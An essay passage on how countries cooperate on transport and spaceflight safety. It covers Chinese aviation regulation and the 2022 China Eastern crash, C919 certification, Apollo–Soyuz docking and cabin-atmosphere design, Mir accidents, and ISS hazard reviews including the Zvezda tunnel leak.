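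Yang also controlled the economics of the industry. William Voss, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, wrote in AeroSafety World's *President's Message* (2007) that other countries worried about maintaining safety while aviation grew, but China was holding safety constant and "letting the rate of growth be the variable". Yang made it harder to become a captain, and told of a Boeing 767 whose nose gear collapsed at the gate in Beijing in an incident involving mostly trainee staff.

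The FAA has no comparable power. It can ground an unsafe airline, but it cannot order a safe one to stop buying aircraft when the country is short of pilots. China therefore achieved a safety record similar to America's partly by using a method it had not learned from the United States.

Some of the limits were looser than they sound. After the Baotou crash, the CAAC capped the number of aircraft that airlines could add in 2005 at 147, according to FlightGlobal's *Government limits airliner deliveries in bid to improve safety*. Airlines already planned to add that many, so the cap, like the early whaling quotas, was set at about what the industry wanted. It prevented further purchases that year but still let the fleet grow by almost 20 per cent. In 2009 the CAAC stopped accepting applications for new airlines until 2010, but Payload Asia's *China tightens grip on airline approval rules* (2009)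 connects this with the financial crisis, so the aim may have been partly to protect existing airlines from competition.

Penalties for individual airlines could also be awkward to apply. In 2018 an Air China co-pilot who was vaping in the cockpit mistakenly switched off the air conditioning, and the crew made an emergency descent. The CAAC cut how much Air China could fly its Boeing 737s. A Chinese aviation professor pointed out the cuts seemed to cover only aircraft based in Beijing, so the airline could reduce its losses by moving some to other branches, according to the Oman Observer's *China clips Air China's wings after descent scare*.

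### Which explanation fits the dates

American help began ten years before the crashes of 1992, so it was not enough by itself. Fuller says crash rates were still high in the late 1990s, despite free training from Boeing and Airbus. The IOSA audits began too late to explain any improvement before 2003.

State power also fails to explain when the record improved, because the state was powerful throughout. In 1992 Zhu Rongji, then a vice-premier, said that to tolerate such lax management would be "a crime against the people". Voss says Chinese regulators slowed the industry's growth in the 1990s after several accidents, yet serious crashes continued until 2004. In 2002 one official gained clear responsibility, wide discretion and a deadline. This change best fits the long gap in serious crashes after Baotou, although Baotou itself happened more than two years into Yang's term.

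The incident figures for 1994 and 2008 alone are not enough to credit Yang with the improvement. If the rate fell by the same proportion every year between them, about 12 per cent, it was already down to 63 by 2002, and more than three-quarters of the drop came before he could have done much. The actual path may have been different.

Newer aircraft may also have helped. Three of the first four crashes in the table involved Soviet-designed airliners, which Chinese airlines were replacing with Boeings and Airbuses. Because the fleet doubled in ten years, at least half of the aircraft flying in 2006 had joined since 1996. Many of these had better warning systems and came with their makers' maintenance schedules and training.

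The most plausible explanation is that foreigners supplied much of the know-how and equipment, and the Chinese state made airlines use them. Yang sent officials to train in the United States and Europe, arranged for foreign manufacturers to advise Chinese airlines, and let foreign investigators visit crash sites. China's limits on growth applied to the whole fleet, most of which flew domestic routes, so he was not acting only to keep foreign routes open. Russia, by contrast, barred some airlines from flying abroad in the 1990s but let them keep flying at home.

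### The 2022 crash and the missing report

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou dived from 29,000 feet into a hillside, killing all 132 people on board. Under ICAO's rules, investigators should publish a final report within a year if possible, and otherwise a statement on each anniversary. The CAAC said in its preliminary findings that the crew were qualified, rested and healthy. In 2023 it said only that the investigation was continuing, because the crash was "very complicated and very rare". In 2024 it repeated that it had found no fault with the aircraft, crew or weather. It published nothing on the 2025 and 2026 anniversaries. According to AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*, the authorities said they were withholding the findings for national security reasons.

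The most informative evidence came from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), to which Chinese investigators had sent the flight recorders for analysis because the aircraft was American-made. On 1 May 2026 the NTSB released its report on the flight data in response to a freedom of information request. The report shows that the fuel switches for both engines moved to "cutoff" together while the aircraft was cruising (Shepardson and Hall, 2026, *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off*). A pilot has to pull each switch up before moving it, so an accidental knock is very unlikely. The control wheel then moved back and forth as the aircraft rolled, which a former NTSB investigator told the Associated Press had "the earmarks of a struggle in the cockpit", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

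The flight data do not show who moved the switches or why. The data recorder lost power at 26,000 feet, but the voice recorder kept running on its battery. American engineers recovered four audio recordings and sent them to the CAAC without keeping a copy, as Regan reports in *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*. Only China can now release them. The CAAC has denied that the crash was intentional.

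If a pilot crashed the aircraft on purpose, the disaster is not evidence that Chinese maintenance or inspection had deteriorated. But other airlines could learn from it, for example about pilots who hide mental illness for fear of losing their licences. The technical cooperation worked. Four American engineers and six Chinese officials prepared the recorder report together, according to the aviation blog Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735*. But as with the cracked fuel rods at Taishan, the public learned the important facts through a foreign organisation.

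### The C919 and Western certification

The C919, made by the state company COMAC, is China's rival to the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320. The CAAC certified it in 2022. The FAA and the CAAC signed a safety agreement in 2005, and since 2017 they have had detailed procedures under it for validating each other's certificates. COMAC therefore has a legal route to American approval, but it has concentrated on Europe.

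EASA confirmed in January 2026 that it had conducted test flights of the C919 in Shanghai. By July the flight tests were nearly finished and had revealed "no major hardware risks", according to unnamed sources cited in *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (Chen, 2026), but it was still unclear when certification might follow. An executive of the group that owns Malaysia Airlines said Western certification would improve the C919's opportunities, according to *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026).

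Trade disputes make it harder to treat the certificate as a purely technical judgement. The C919's engines come from a joint venture of General Electric and the French company Safran, and for several weeks in mid-2025 the United States suspended licences to export engine technology to COMAC. China can also apply pressure. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reports claims that Airbus deliveries to China were late because Europe was slow to approve the C919. If EASA appeared to approve an aircraft to protect Airbus's sales, buyers would trust its certificates less, including the one for the C919.

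Unlike Russian manufacturers in the 1990s, China can also get round Western approval, because it has a huge home market and neighbours willing to accept its certificates. The C919 made its first international commercial flight in August 2026, according to Euronews' *Can China's C919 jet take on Boeing and Airbus?* (2026). Wu (2026) reports in *Beyond Western Validation* that airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam already fly nine of COMAC's smaller C909s and have carried more than 700,000 passengers, and that Air Cambodia agreed in July to buy 20. The FAA sent engineers to China to help certify the C909, then called the ARJ-21, but its foreign customers bought it without an American certificate.

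## Apollo–Soyuz: building safe hardware without sharing secrets

The engineers who prepared the July 1975 docking of an American Apollo with a Soviet Soyuz agreed on the parts where the two spacecraft met, and asked each other mainly about failures that could endanger both crews. They had less access to each other's designs than the FAA later had to Russia's Il-103. The Soviet launch rocket derived from a ballistic missile, and neither country would open its whole programme to the other.

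### From a rescue proposal to a joint flight

The original aim was to let each country rescue the other's stranded crews, which was impossible in 1970 because American and Soviet spacecraft could not dock with each other. CSIS traces part of the inspiration to *Marooned*, a 1969 film in which the Soviets help rescue American astronauts. On 31 July 1970 NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, proposed talks on a compatible docking system to Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Keldysh consulted the Soviet leadership before agreeing, according to RussianSpaceWeb, and a small American team flew to Moscow in October.

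*The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), NASA's official history of the project, reports that the two sides signed an agreement within three days of talks. American diplomats and intelligence officers had told the NASA team to expect endless talk and then a refusal. The NASA flight director Glynn Lunney thought that 98 per cent of the agreement came from a draft by the Soviet designer Konstantin Feoktistov. Most of these engineers had never met before, so long-standing working ties cannot explain the speed, which was probably due to permission from the top.

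In January 1971 NASA proposed testing the new docking system on existing spacecraft. The first plan was to dock an Apollo with a Salyut, the Soviet space station, but by May 1972 a Soyuz had replaced the Salyut in the plan. That month President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed an agreement that promised a joint flight in 1975. Engineers had by then spent 18 months establishing that the flight was feasible.

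Lunney and Konstantin Bushuyev ran the project as technical directors. Under them, five joint working groups dealt with mission planning, guidance, docking hardware, communications and life support. Each group had an American and a Soviet co-chairman, who both signed the minutes. Even so, Lunney complained in August 1973 that Soviet data were arriving up to nine months late (*The Partnership*).

Caldwell Johnson, NASA's docking designer, considered making each country solely responsible for certain parts of the docking system. He decided that dividing up the work would take as long as doing it, and asked instead for frequent meetings between designers who could make decisions on the spot. At an early discussion in Houston, eight engineers, one of them bilingual, had made themselves understood with sketches and hand gestures.

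### A docking ring with no male or female half

In 1970 both countries docked by steering a probe on one spacecraft into a cone on the other. Two craft with the same part could not dock. This hardly mattered when one country equipped both craft for a planned mission, but a rescue craft might have the wrong part. Apollo crews also had to dismantle the docking equipment before they could move between craft, and the early Soyuz version had no internal passage.

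Johnson wanted an "androgynous" system, with two similar halves, either of which could play the active part. Such a design also suited a mission between equals, and Jenks writes in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace* that the engineers knew their work had to serve political goals. But the technical case came first, since Johnson had already proposed such a design in 1967 for purely American use. NASA turned it down then because the existing hardware was good enough.

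The Soviet designer Vladimir Syromyatnikov produced his own variation on Johnson's idea, and the two teams settled on a mechanism that worked in five steps:

1. The active craft extends a ring that carries three solid guides and sits on shock absorbers. The passive craft keeps its ring pulled in.
2. As the craft meet, the guides on each ring slide between those on the other and bring the rings into line.
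3. Latches on the active ring catch the passive craft, and the shock absorbers take up the remaining motion.
4. An electric winch reels in a cable, which retracts the ring and draws the two craft together.
5. Hooks around the rim lock the craft to each other and compress the seals, so that the crews can open the hatches.

*The Partnership* explains that the teams disagreed about the number of guides because they expected different failures. The Americans' hydraulic shock absorbers were most likely to fail by leaking, which would cause one to collapse on impact, so they wanted four guides and eight absorbers to spread the load. The Soviets' electromechanical absorbers were more likely to jam, so they preferred three guides and six absorbers, to have fewer absorbers that could fail.

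The two sides started from the Soviet arrangement because the Soviets had done far more work on theirs. Each side could build its own type of shock absorber as long as it absorbed the docking forces. Houston designed the capture latches, and the Soviets supplied the design for the hooks, which they had already flown.

Testing started with a two-fifths-scale model in December 1972. The engineers spent 14 weeks of 1973 on development tests. They spent the summer of 1974 qualifying the hardware in Houston, which included testing it under the heaviest expected docking loads. That December the crew of Soyuz 16 rehearsed the Soviet half of the mission in orbit, using a ring that imitated Apollo's. They worked the latches, retracted the ring and then blew it off with explosive charges to test the emergency release.

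### Two kinds of air

Apollo's cabin held almost pure oxygen at about 5 pounds per square inch (psi), roughly a third of the pressure at sea level. Soyuz held a gas mixture close to ordinary air at 14.7 psi. Pure oxygen made fire more dangerous, as NASA had learned when three astronauts died in a ground test in 1967. The nitrogen in Soyuz's air reduced that danger, but if the pressure around a person falls quickly, nitrogen dissolved in the body can form bubbles and cause decompression sickness, or "the bends".

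A rough measure of the risk is the ratio of nitrogen pressure in the body to the total pressure in the new cabin:

*R* = nitrogen pressure before the move ÷ cabin pressure after it

The physiologist J. S. Haldane found in the early twentieth century that divers could usually halve the pressure around them safely. Air is about 79 per cent nitrogen, so halving the pressure gives an *R* of 2 × 0.79, or about 1.6.

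| Move | Nitrogen pressure before | Pressure after | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Soyuz to Apollo | 0.79 × 14.7 = 11.6 psi | 5.0 psi | 2.3 |
| Lowered Soyuz to Apollo | 0.69 × 10 = 6.9 psi | 5.0 psi | 1.4 |
| Lowered Soyuz to an American spacesuit | 6.9 psi | 3.7 psi | 1.9 |

A cosmonaut moving straight from a Soyuz at its normal cabin pressure into Apollo would have been well above Haldane's limit. He could have breathed pure oxygen first to wash out the nitrogen, but lowering the ratio from 2.3 to 1.6 would have taken more than three hours, on the common assumption that the slowest tissues lose half their nitrogen in six hours.

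In October 1972 the Soviets offered to lower the pressure in Soyuz instead, eventually to about 10 psi. At that pressure the air was about 31 per cent oxygen, which gave the crew the same 3.1 psi of oxygen as at sea level. On the Soyuz 16 rehearsal the crew made most of the reduction within nine hours of launch. On the joint flight this timing left the crew more than a day to adjust before docking.

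Even after the cabin pressure was lowered, crews could still get decompression sickness if they went from it to spacesuit pressure. Robertson and Cooke (1974), in *Decompression sickness in simulated Apollo-Soyuz space missions*, kept volunteers in the 10 psi mixture for eight hours and then reduced the pressure to that of a spacesuit. Five of 21 developed symptoms, even after an hour on pure oxygen. The planners had already decided that crews would not need to transfer through open space.

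A single atmosphere for both craft would have been simpler, but Apollo could not operate above 325 millimetres of mercury (6.3 psi), and the Soviets would not allow more than 40 per cent oxygen because of the fire risk (*The Partnership*). At those limits, the oxygen pressure would have been 2.5 psi, which is breathable but would have left neither side any margin. The crews also could not simply open the hatches, because if the two cabins were about equal in size, the pressure would have settled at 7.5 psi, too high for Apollo.

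NASA built a docking module, in effect an airlock, which Apollo carried on its nose. Astronauts going to Soyuz closed the hatch behind them, added nitrogen until the pressure matched Soyuz's, and opened the hatch on the far side. They reversed the process on the way back.

The talks also changed Soviet equipment. NASA learned only in October 1972 that Soyuz had never carried a gas supply for restoring cabin pressure in an emergency. The Soviets agreed to NASA's suggestion to add one.

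### Hazards that crossed the hatch

Each country certified its own spacecraft, and the two sides prepared joint safety assessments only for rendezvous, docking, crew transfer and undocking. NASA (2010) summarises seven of these assessments for Soyuz, covering docking latches, propulsion, fire safety, explosive devices, cabin pressure, manufacture and testing, and radio commands.

The exhaust from Apollo's thrusters could have damaged Soyuz, so the Americans agreed to shut off the forward-firing engines within two seconds of capture. They also agreed to use only two of the four roll thrusters while docked, to avoid straining Soyuz's solar panels. To settle these limits, the Soviets needed to know what the thrusters would do to Soyuz, but not how to build them.

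To prevent fires, the engineers had to consider everything a crew might carry through the hatch. NASA would not let cosmonauts enter Apollo's oxygen atmosphere in wool or cotton, and offered them its own fireproof cloth. The Soviets chose to develop their own instead. According to *The Partnership*, their cloth, called Lola, stopped burning on its own in pure oxygen, while the American material tended to keep burning slowly. The Soviets also adopted American flammability tests, so both countries used the same test method while keeping their own fabrics.

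Both governments controlled what their engineers could say. Soviet engineers needed their managers' approval before handing anything over, and NASA staff had to show that they needed a piece of information for the flight. NASA found it best to describe an Apollo system first and then ask about its Soyuz counterpart. Sometimes the Soviets refused the American description because it would have obliged them to describe their own system in return. Neither side formally reviewed the other's launch rocket.

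NASA filled some of the gaps with its own reports. One compared the explosive devices on the two craft and gave a safe current of 50 milliamps for the Soyuz devices, a twentieth of the Apollo figure. Stray radio energy was therefore a more serious concern on Soyuz. The Soviets had tested a full-scale mock-up to show that transmitters would not set the devices off.

In an emergency, a crewman might have had to return to Earth in the other country's spacecraft. An astronaut landing in a Soyuz would have depended on its parachutes and descent valves, which the joint assessments did not cover.

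NASA's independent safety panel had no first-hand data on Soyuz, so it relied on the American working-group chairmen's opinions of their Soviet colleagues. Partly on that basis, it concluded that the joint phase was about as safe as earlier flights in Earth orbit. In February 1975 the panel asked to question Bushuyev. Because Russian uses one word, *bezopasnost'*, for both safety and security, an interpreter first assured him that the panel had nothing to do with intelligence (*The Partnership*). Lunney also asked the panel to imagine Soviet inspectors finding that, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, NASA had dealt with a false alarm by disconnecting the warning light.

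George Low, by then NASA's deputy administrator, worried that the joint plans covered only the emergencies people had foreseen, and that no single commander or flight director had authority over both craft if something else went wrong.

### What the Soviets disclosed

Three cosmonauts died on Soyuz 11 in June 1971 when their cabin lost its air on the way home. Early Soviet explanations were so vague that the Americans could not tell whether a hatch seal or a valve had failed. In October 1973, Bushuyev gave them a full account, which *The Partnership* reproduces.

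Twelve explosive charges had fired together instead of in sequence as the modules separated. The shock opened a valve that should have stayed shut until much later in the descent. The cabin began losing air at 168 kilometres, and the crew, who wore no spacesuits, died within about 30 seconds. The Soviets had since redesigned the valve, weakened the explosive bolts and put crews in pressure suits for launch and landing. NASA's specialists checked the Soviet account against the pressure and thruster data and found it consistent.

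This fault posed little threat while the two craft were docked, so an interface-only rule would not have required Bushuyev to explain it. The Americans wanted the details anyway, because how an organisation investigates a fatal accident is good evidence of whether its other assurances can be trusted. Bushuyev apparently had to persuade many people in Moscow to let him share them.

The Soviets were much less candid about their space stations. Bushuyev said the flight of Salyut 2, a military station, was normal, although American tracking stations had detected it breaking into many pieces. Another senior Soviet official said that Cosmos 557, a space station that had failed soon after launch, had nothing to do with crewed flight. When Soyuz 15 failed to dock with Salyut 3, another military station, in August 1974, the Soviets described the flight as a test of automatic docking that had ended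 as planned. The crew had been meant to live on the station. But the Soviets correctly said that the joint mission would not use the faulty docking system.

The Soviets disclosed failures faster when they affected the joint flight. On 5 April 1975 a Soyuz rocket went off course because a faulty relay had kept its stages from separating properly. The escape system brought the two cosmonauts down in deep snow. Bushuyev discussed the failure with Lunney by telephone three days later and gave a detailed briefing in May, even though the exchange did not cover launch rockets. He explained that the joint mission would use a version of the rocket with a different relay and altered circuits, which had already flown ten times.

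American openness could also be an obstacle. The Soviets offered five days' notice of the Soyuz 16 launch if NASA would not tell the press. NASA refused to keep a secret about a joint activity, so it learned of the launch only afterward.

### Proxmire's objections and the replies

The best-known critic was Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat whose subcommittee handled NASA's budget. In April 1975 he counted failures on five of 18 crewed Soyuz flights since 1967, including two that had killed four cosmonauts (*The Partnership*). NASA could not dispute this bad record, but replied that the particular faults either had been fixed or did not affect the joint phase. Tom Stafford, the American commander, pointed out that the escape system had saved the crew in the April failure.

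In July Proxmire released testimony in which a CIA official doubted that the Soviets could control two missions at once. Two cosmonauts were already aboard Salyut 4. Time's *APOLLO-COI-03* reports that NASA rejected Proxmire's request to postpone the joint flight. Bushuyev had promised separate control centres and teams, with priority for the joint mission. NASA had also calculated for itself that the two Soviet missions would need the same ground station only twice, once for about 30 seconds and once for about 90 seconds (*The Partnership*).

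Concerns about technology transfer were harder to dismiss. Proxmire, citing CIA data, said that some technology had already reached the Soviet Union, but that the Soviets gained most from watching how NASA managed a project. The interface-only method could do little to prevent this, because Soviet engineers working with NASA for three years were almost certain to see how it planned and reviewed its work. In a foreword to the official history, Christopher Kraft, the head of NASA's Houston centre, conceded that both sides had learned things but thought that the benefits probably outweighed the threat.

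The Americans gained as well. They had expected Soyuz to be inferior, but found that some of its critical control systems had three independent channels where Apollo had two. They also got a largely Soviet docking design. CSIS thinks a docking project with China could limit the same risk of revealing secrets by using only technology China already has, though US law restricts NASA's dealings with China.

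### Poison gas in Apollo's cabin

The two craft docked on 17 July 1975 and again two days later. Apollo's docking ring was active the first time and Soyuz's the second. The cosmonauts landed safely, but the American crew were in serious danger during their separate return on 24 July.

NASA's *Apollo Soyuz Mission Anomaly Report No. 1* (1975) describes how a toxic propellant entered the Apollo capsule during its descent. At 30,000 feet the crew should have set two switches to start the automatic landing sequence, but they did so 55 seconds late. When the first parachutes failed to appear, the crew released them by hand. The automatic sequence would have turned off the thrusters, but the crew did not, and the thrusters fired hard to steady the swinging capsule. Meanwhile, a valve had opened to let in outside air, which carried the propellant, nitrogen tetroxide, in with it.

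The three astronauts breathed the fumes for 4 minutes and 40 seconds because their oxygen masks were out of reach until after landing. NASA estimated their average exposure at about 250 parts per million of nitrogen dioxide, seven times the emergency limit for a five-minute exposure. It listed 300 to 400 parts per million as fatal within a few minutes. The men recovered in a hospital in Hawaii.

The joint safety assessments could not have caught Apollo's accident, since it happened days after the craft had separated. The accident came from a landing procedure that needed several manual steps in a few seconds, and NASA responded by ordering designers of future craft to allow for crew error in every critical function. This undercut a common American complaint about Soyuz, that its crews mostly monitored automatic systems. Pilots disliked that role, and in early 1974 Aviation Week, drawing on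 conversations with astronauts, had said that some of Soyuz's capabilities were below those of NASA's first crewed spacecraft.

### Nearly twenty years without another American on Soyuz

The joint flight was Apollo's last, and NASA launched no more crews until the space shuttle flew in 1981. In 1977 the two countries agreed to study a shuttle flight to a Salyut station, but relations were deteriorating. The Reagan administration let the space agreement lapse in 1982 in response to martial law in Poland. According to NASA, the next American to fly on a Soyuz launched in March 1995, under an agreement signed after the Soviet Union dissolved.

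The lack of an American spacecraft explains the gap only until 1981. For the rest of that decade both countries sent crews into orbit, but neither could readily rescue the other's. The danger that had justified the docking system remained, as did many of the engineers who had built it, but that was not enough without the governments' support.

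## Shuttle–Mir and the International Space Station: whose safety rules apply

Norman Thagard, the American who flew on a Soyuz in March 1995, spent nearly four months on the Russian space station Mir. The Apollo–Soyuz engineers had limited their joint work to hazards that could pass from one spacecraft to the other during two days of docked flight. That was too narrow for Thagard's stay, because he lived among Russian equipment, depended on it for air and would have to escape in a Russian capsule in an emergency. NASA now had to judge the safety of a whole spacecraft that the Russians had designed, and then build the International Space Station with them.

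Six more Americans had lived on Mir by June 1998. The shuttle docked there nine times, using a mechanism derived from the Apollo–Soyuz one. NASA paid Russia roughly $400 million. Both governments treated the programme as the first phase of the International Space Station.

### Written analysis and flight experience

NASA's engineers listed every hazard they could think of, what might cause it, what would prevent it and how they knew the prevention worked. Their main design rule concerned fault tolerance, the number of failures a system can suffer without an accident. The rule required that no two failures or mistakes together could kill someone or destroy the station. For example, an engine that must not fire while its spacecraft is docked needs three independent barriers against firing.

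Suppose, with invented figures, that each barrier fails once in 1,000 missions. If the failures are independent, all three barriers fail together once in a billion missions. But if a faulty software command that removes all three occurs once in 100,000 missions, the risk is about 10,000 times higher. Confidence in the rule therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that the barriers are independent.

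Russian engineers also had written standards, but they gave more weight to hardware that had flown many times, to crews who could repair it, and to the judgement of a chief designer who was personally responsible for the spacecraft. Part of the difference came from how the spacecraft were used. A shuttle returned after a week or two, and technicians overhauled it on the ground. Mir's core had been in orbit since 1986 and would never return, so its designers expected parts to fail and cosmonauts to replace them.

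Neither approach has a clearly better record. NASA lost two shuttles and 14 people in 135 flights, despite its extensive paperwork. Soyuz has had two fatal flights in roughly 150, the most recent in 1971.

### Mir in 1997

Mir's main oxygen system could support three people. When six were aboard, the crew also burned canisters of a chemical that gives off oxygen, each enough for one person for about a day. On 23 February 1997 a canister caught fire and filled the station with smoke. The flames blocked the way to one of the two Soyuz capsules, each of which had only three seats. Jerry Linenger, the American aboard, found that his first breathing mask did not work.

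Russian controllers did not tell NASA about the fire until hours later. NASA's first public statement said the fire had burned for about 90 seconds, but Linenger put it at about 14 minutes.

In March a Progress cargo ship narrowly missed Mir while the commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, steered it by remote control. Russia wanted to know whether cosmonauts could dock the ships by hand, because the automatic system came from Ukraine and was expensive. By most accounts, NASA did not understand how close the ship had come until after the next attempt. On 25 June Tsibliyev tried again. Controllers had left the radar off because they suspected it had spoiled the television picture in March, so he had to judge the ship's speed largely from the picture. The seven-tonne Progress hit the Spektr module and punctured it. The crew cut the cables that ran through the hatch and sealed the module off, which saved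 the station but left it with about half its electricity.

NASA's method might have caught this, because it would have required someone to list "cargo ship strikes station" as a hazard on a form and explain how the pilot would know his speed without radar. But the Russians regarded the test as their own business and did not have to fill in the form.

A December 1994 directive had already set up a joint commission under Thomas Stafford, the American commander of Apollo–Soyuz, and the Russian academician Vladimir Utkin. Its job was to make recommendations on safety and on how well the programme was working, according to the Stafford-Utkin Joint Commission's *International Space Station Phase 1 Program Joint Final Report*. In September 1997 Stafford's group and a separate panel under Thomas Young, a retired aerospace executive, both advised NASA to keep sending astronauts. But NASA's inspector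 general had reported doubts about Mir's safety to Congress, and the chairman of the House science committee opposed another stay. NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, approved it on the day of launch.

NASA replaced Wendy Lawrence, who was too small for the Russian spacesuit, with David Wolf because it now wanted every American on Mir to be able to make repairs outside.

NASA argued that the crew always had a Soyuz to escape in and that living with breakdowns was useful practice for the International Space Station. The February fire had weakened the first argument by cutting off half the escape seats. NASA also had a reason to continue that had little to do with Mir, because the new station needed a Russian module for its first living quarters and NASA might have lost that module if it stopped sending crews to Mir. Reviewers who knew this would have found it hard to recommend stopping. In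 the event, Mir had no further accident that serious while Americans were aboard.

### From hazard report to acceptance

For the new station, the two agencies agreed in 1998 that NASA would set the overall safety requirements. Russia could write its own detailed ones as long as they met or exceeded NASA's. A real hazard, a piece of debris piercing the Russian module Zvezda, is a good illustration of the procedure:

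1. **Hazard report.** Engineers describe the hazard (debris punctures the hull and the cabin loses its air), list the causes and rate the worst outcome. This one is catastrophic, because the crew could die.
2. **Controls.** They say what will prevent the accident. A module cannot carry two spare hulls, so the two-failure rule does not work here. NASA instead set a limit on the probability of a puncture, which the builder had to meet with shielding.
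3. **Verification.** Every control needs evidence from a test, an analysis or an inspection. For shields, engineers fire pellets at samples and put the results into a computer model of the module.
4. **Panel review.** A safety panel examines the report when the design is preliminary, again when it is final, and once more when the evidence is in. It can send the report back each time.
5. **Decision.** If the evidence is complete, the panel accepts the report. If a requirement remains unmet, the station's managers have to decide whether to accept the risk, and on what conditions.

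American and Russian specialists reviewed the hazards of the Russian modules together. Russia agreed to supply data for the safety reviews, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted that NASA had to approve any departure from the requirements before it could approve launches of American and partner hardware. The modules also had to work as one station. The International Space Station Independent Safety Task Force's 2007 report to Congress described checks that parts physically fitted together, tests of several elements together, and a review before each stage of assembly.

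Russia now uses the same kind of hazard reports for its own protection. In April 2026 the joint commission recommended that NASA give the Russians updated reports on Boeing's troubled Starliner capsule before its next flight to the station, according to ISS Tracker's *ISS module cracking still unresolved despite stopping air leaks*.

### Equivalence and waivers

"Meet or exceed" meant comparing what two rules achieved instead of how they were worded. For instance, a Russian weld could pass under a Russian standard if that standard controlled the same flaws at least as strictly as the American one. This was sensible because rewriting every Russian drawing to American rules would have taken years and might have introduced new mistakes. GAO reported that by 1999 NASA was satisfied with Russian quality assurance.

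Equivalence did not resolve cases where the hardware clearly fell short of safety requirements. In March 2000 GAO's *Russian Compliance With Safety Requirements* listed four significant failings in Zvezda and in Zarya, the station's first module. They had too little debris shielding, could not keep working without cabin pressure, had windows whose design nobody had verified, and were too noisy. NASA officials blamed a shortage of Russian money, designs that reused existing hardware, and technical disagreements. Lack of money was evidently not the only cause, because the United States had paid for Zarya and owned it.

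Zvezda's shielding needed the most striking waiver. NASA allowed a module at most a 2.4 per cent chance of a puncture over 15 years, and Zvezda's was 25 per cent, according to the Las Vegas Sun. NASA accepted the module on the understanding that better shielding would follow about three and a half years after launch. At a constant rate, the risk over that period comes to roughly 6.5 per cent, more than twice the limit for the full 15 years. Spacewalkers fitted six extra panels in 2002 and 17 more in 2007, later than planned. As far as is publicly known, nothing has pierced the hull.

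The noise got a cheaper remedy. Early crews would install mufflers and meanwhile wear earplugs, Furniss reported in FlightGlobal.

NASA could formally have refused Zvezda, but the module was already late and no crew could live on the station without it. The backup NASA had begun building could steer the station but had no living quarters. A buyer with so little leverage tends to judge the risks of the only available module acceptable. Still, the procedure did some good because it listed the shortfalls, with reasons and planned repairs, where auditors could find them.

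### A drilled hole and a misfiring module

In August 2018 the station began losing air through a two-millimetre hole in a docked Soyuz. The crew plugged it with epoxy and gauze. The hole appeared to have been drilled, probably on the ground, but Russian officials suggested that somebody might have made it in orbit, and Russian media later accused an American astronaut. NASA rejected the accusation. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, has never published its findings, so NASA had to keep flying people on Soyuz even though its maker would not explain the hole.

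The other incident more closely resembles the invented example of the faulty command. On 29 July 2021 a new Russian laboratory, Nauka, fired its thrusters a few hours after docking. The station kept its orbit but lost its orientation, turning about one and a half times before other Russian thrusters brought it under control. The Moscow Times' *State of Russia's ISS Segment Sparks Safety Concerns* incorrectly describes it as tilting out of orbit. Roscosmos blamed a software fault that had triggered a command for the module to back away. Nobody was hurt, but one bad command seems to have got past whatever barriers Nauka had against firing while docked.

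### The leak in Zvezda's transfer tunnel

A short tunnel, known by its Russian initials PrK, connects the back of Zvezda to a docking port for cargo ships. In September 2019 the station began losing slightly more air than usual. Pearlman (2020), in *ISS*, collected the agencies' statements on the search that followed. Crews shut the hatches for days to compare the pressure in each module. Two cosmonauts then let a tea bag float in the closed tunnel, filmed which way it drifted, and found a crack. Inspectors later measured one crack at 22 millimetres long and a tenth of a millimetre wide. In March 2021 cosmonauts drilled small holes at the ends of the cracks to stop them growing, then covered them with sealant and patches. The Russian builder said it was agreeing each stage of the repair with NASA.

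The repair did not last:

| Date | State of the leak | Response |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Growing | NASA said crews were safe |
| Later in 2024 | Up to 1.7 kg of air a day | NASA gave it its highest risk rating |
| June–July 2025 | Much smaller after new sealing | NASA delayed a private crew's launch to check |
| March 2026 | None, NASA told Congress | The tunnel stayed shut when not in use |
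| June 2026 | 0.9 kg a day | Five of the seven crew sheltered |
| November 2026 | Still unrepaired | The partners left the tunnel closed for good |

NASA's main fear is that a crack will suddenly lengthen and the tunnel will burst, which SpaceNews reported in November 2024 as fear of a "catastrophic failure". NASA scores risks from one to five for likelihood and again for severity, and the cracks got the top score on both. The lost air is a smaller danger. The station holds about a tonne of air, so even the worst leak rate in Space Daily's *A Russian module called Zvezda has been venting the space station's air* (2026) was less than 0.2 per cent a day, and cargo ships can replace what is lost.

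The two agencies disagreed about the cause as well as the danger. *The ISS has been leaking for 5 years* quotes Bob Cabana, a former astronaut who chairs the American side of the joint commission, on the disagreement. The Russians thought tiny vibrations had probably fatigued the metal. NASA suspected a combination of factors, including pressure, stresses left over from manufacture, the properties of the metal and its surroundings. If vibration is the only cause, engineers can look for its source and patch the damage, but if the metal itself is in poor condition, they should expect new cracks in places nobody has patched.

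Cabana said the Russians believed it was safe to carry on and the Americans believed it was unsafe, but neither side could prove its case to the other. This is the old difference between the two safety cultures. Engineers who trust flight experience ask why a tunnel that has leaked for years without breaking should break now, while those who work from hazard reports ask for evidence that it won't. The second approach is better for cracks, because a crack can grow slowly for years and then cause a sudden failure, so a long quiet period is poor evidence of safety.

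While they argued, the agencies took precautions that did not depend on who was right. They kept the tunnel shut except when crews were moving cargo. Whenever it was open, NASA also had its crew close a hatch between the American and Russian segments, and each crew stayed in its own segment. In June 2025 the agencies agreed to lower the tunnel's pressure to 100 millimetres of mercury, about an eighth of normal, which reduced the air's outward force on the cracked metal to the same fraction.

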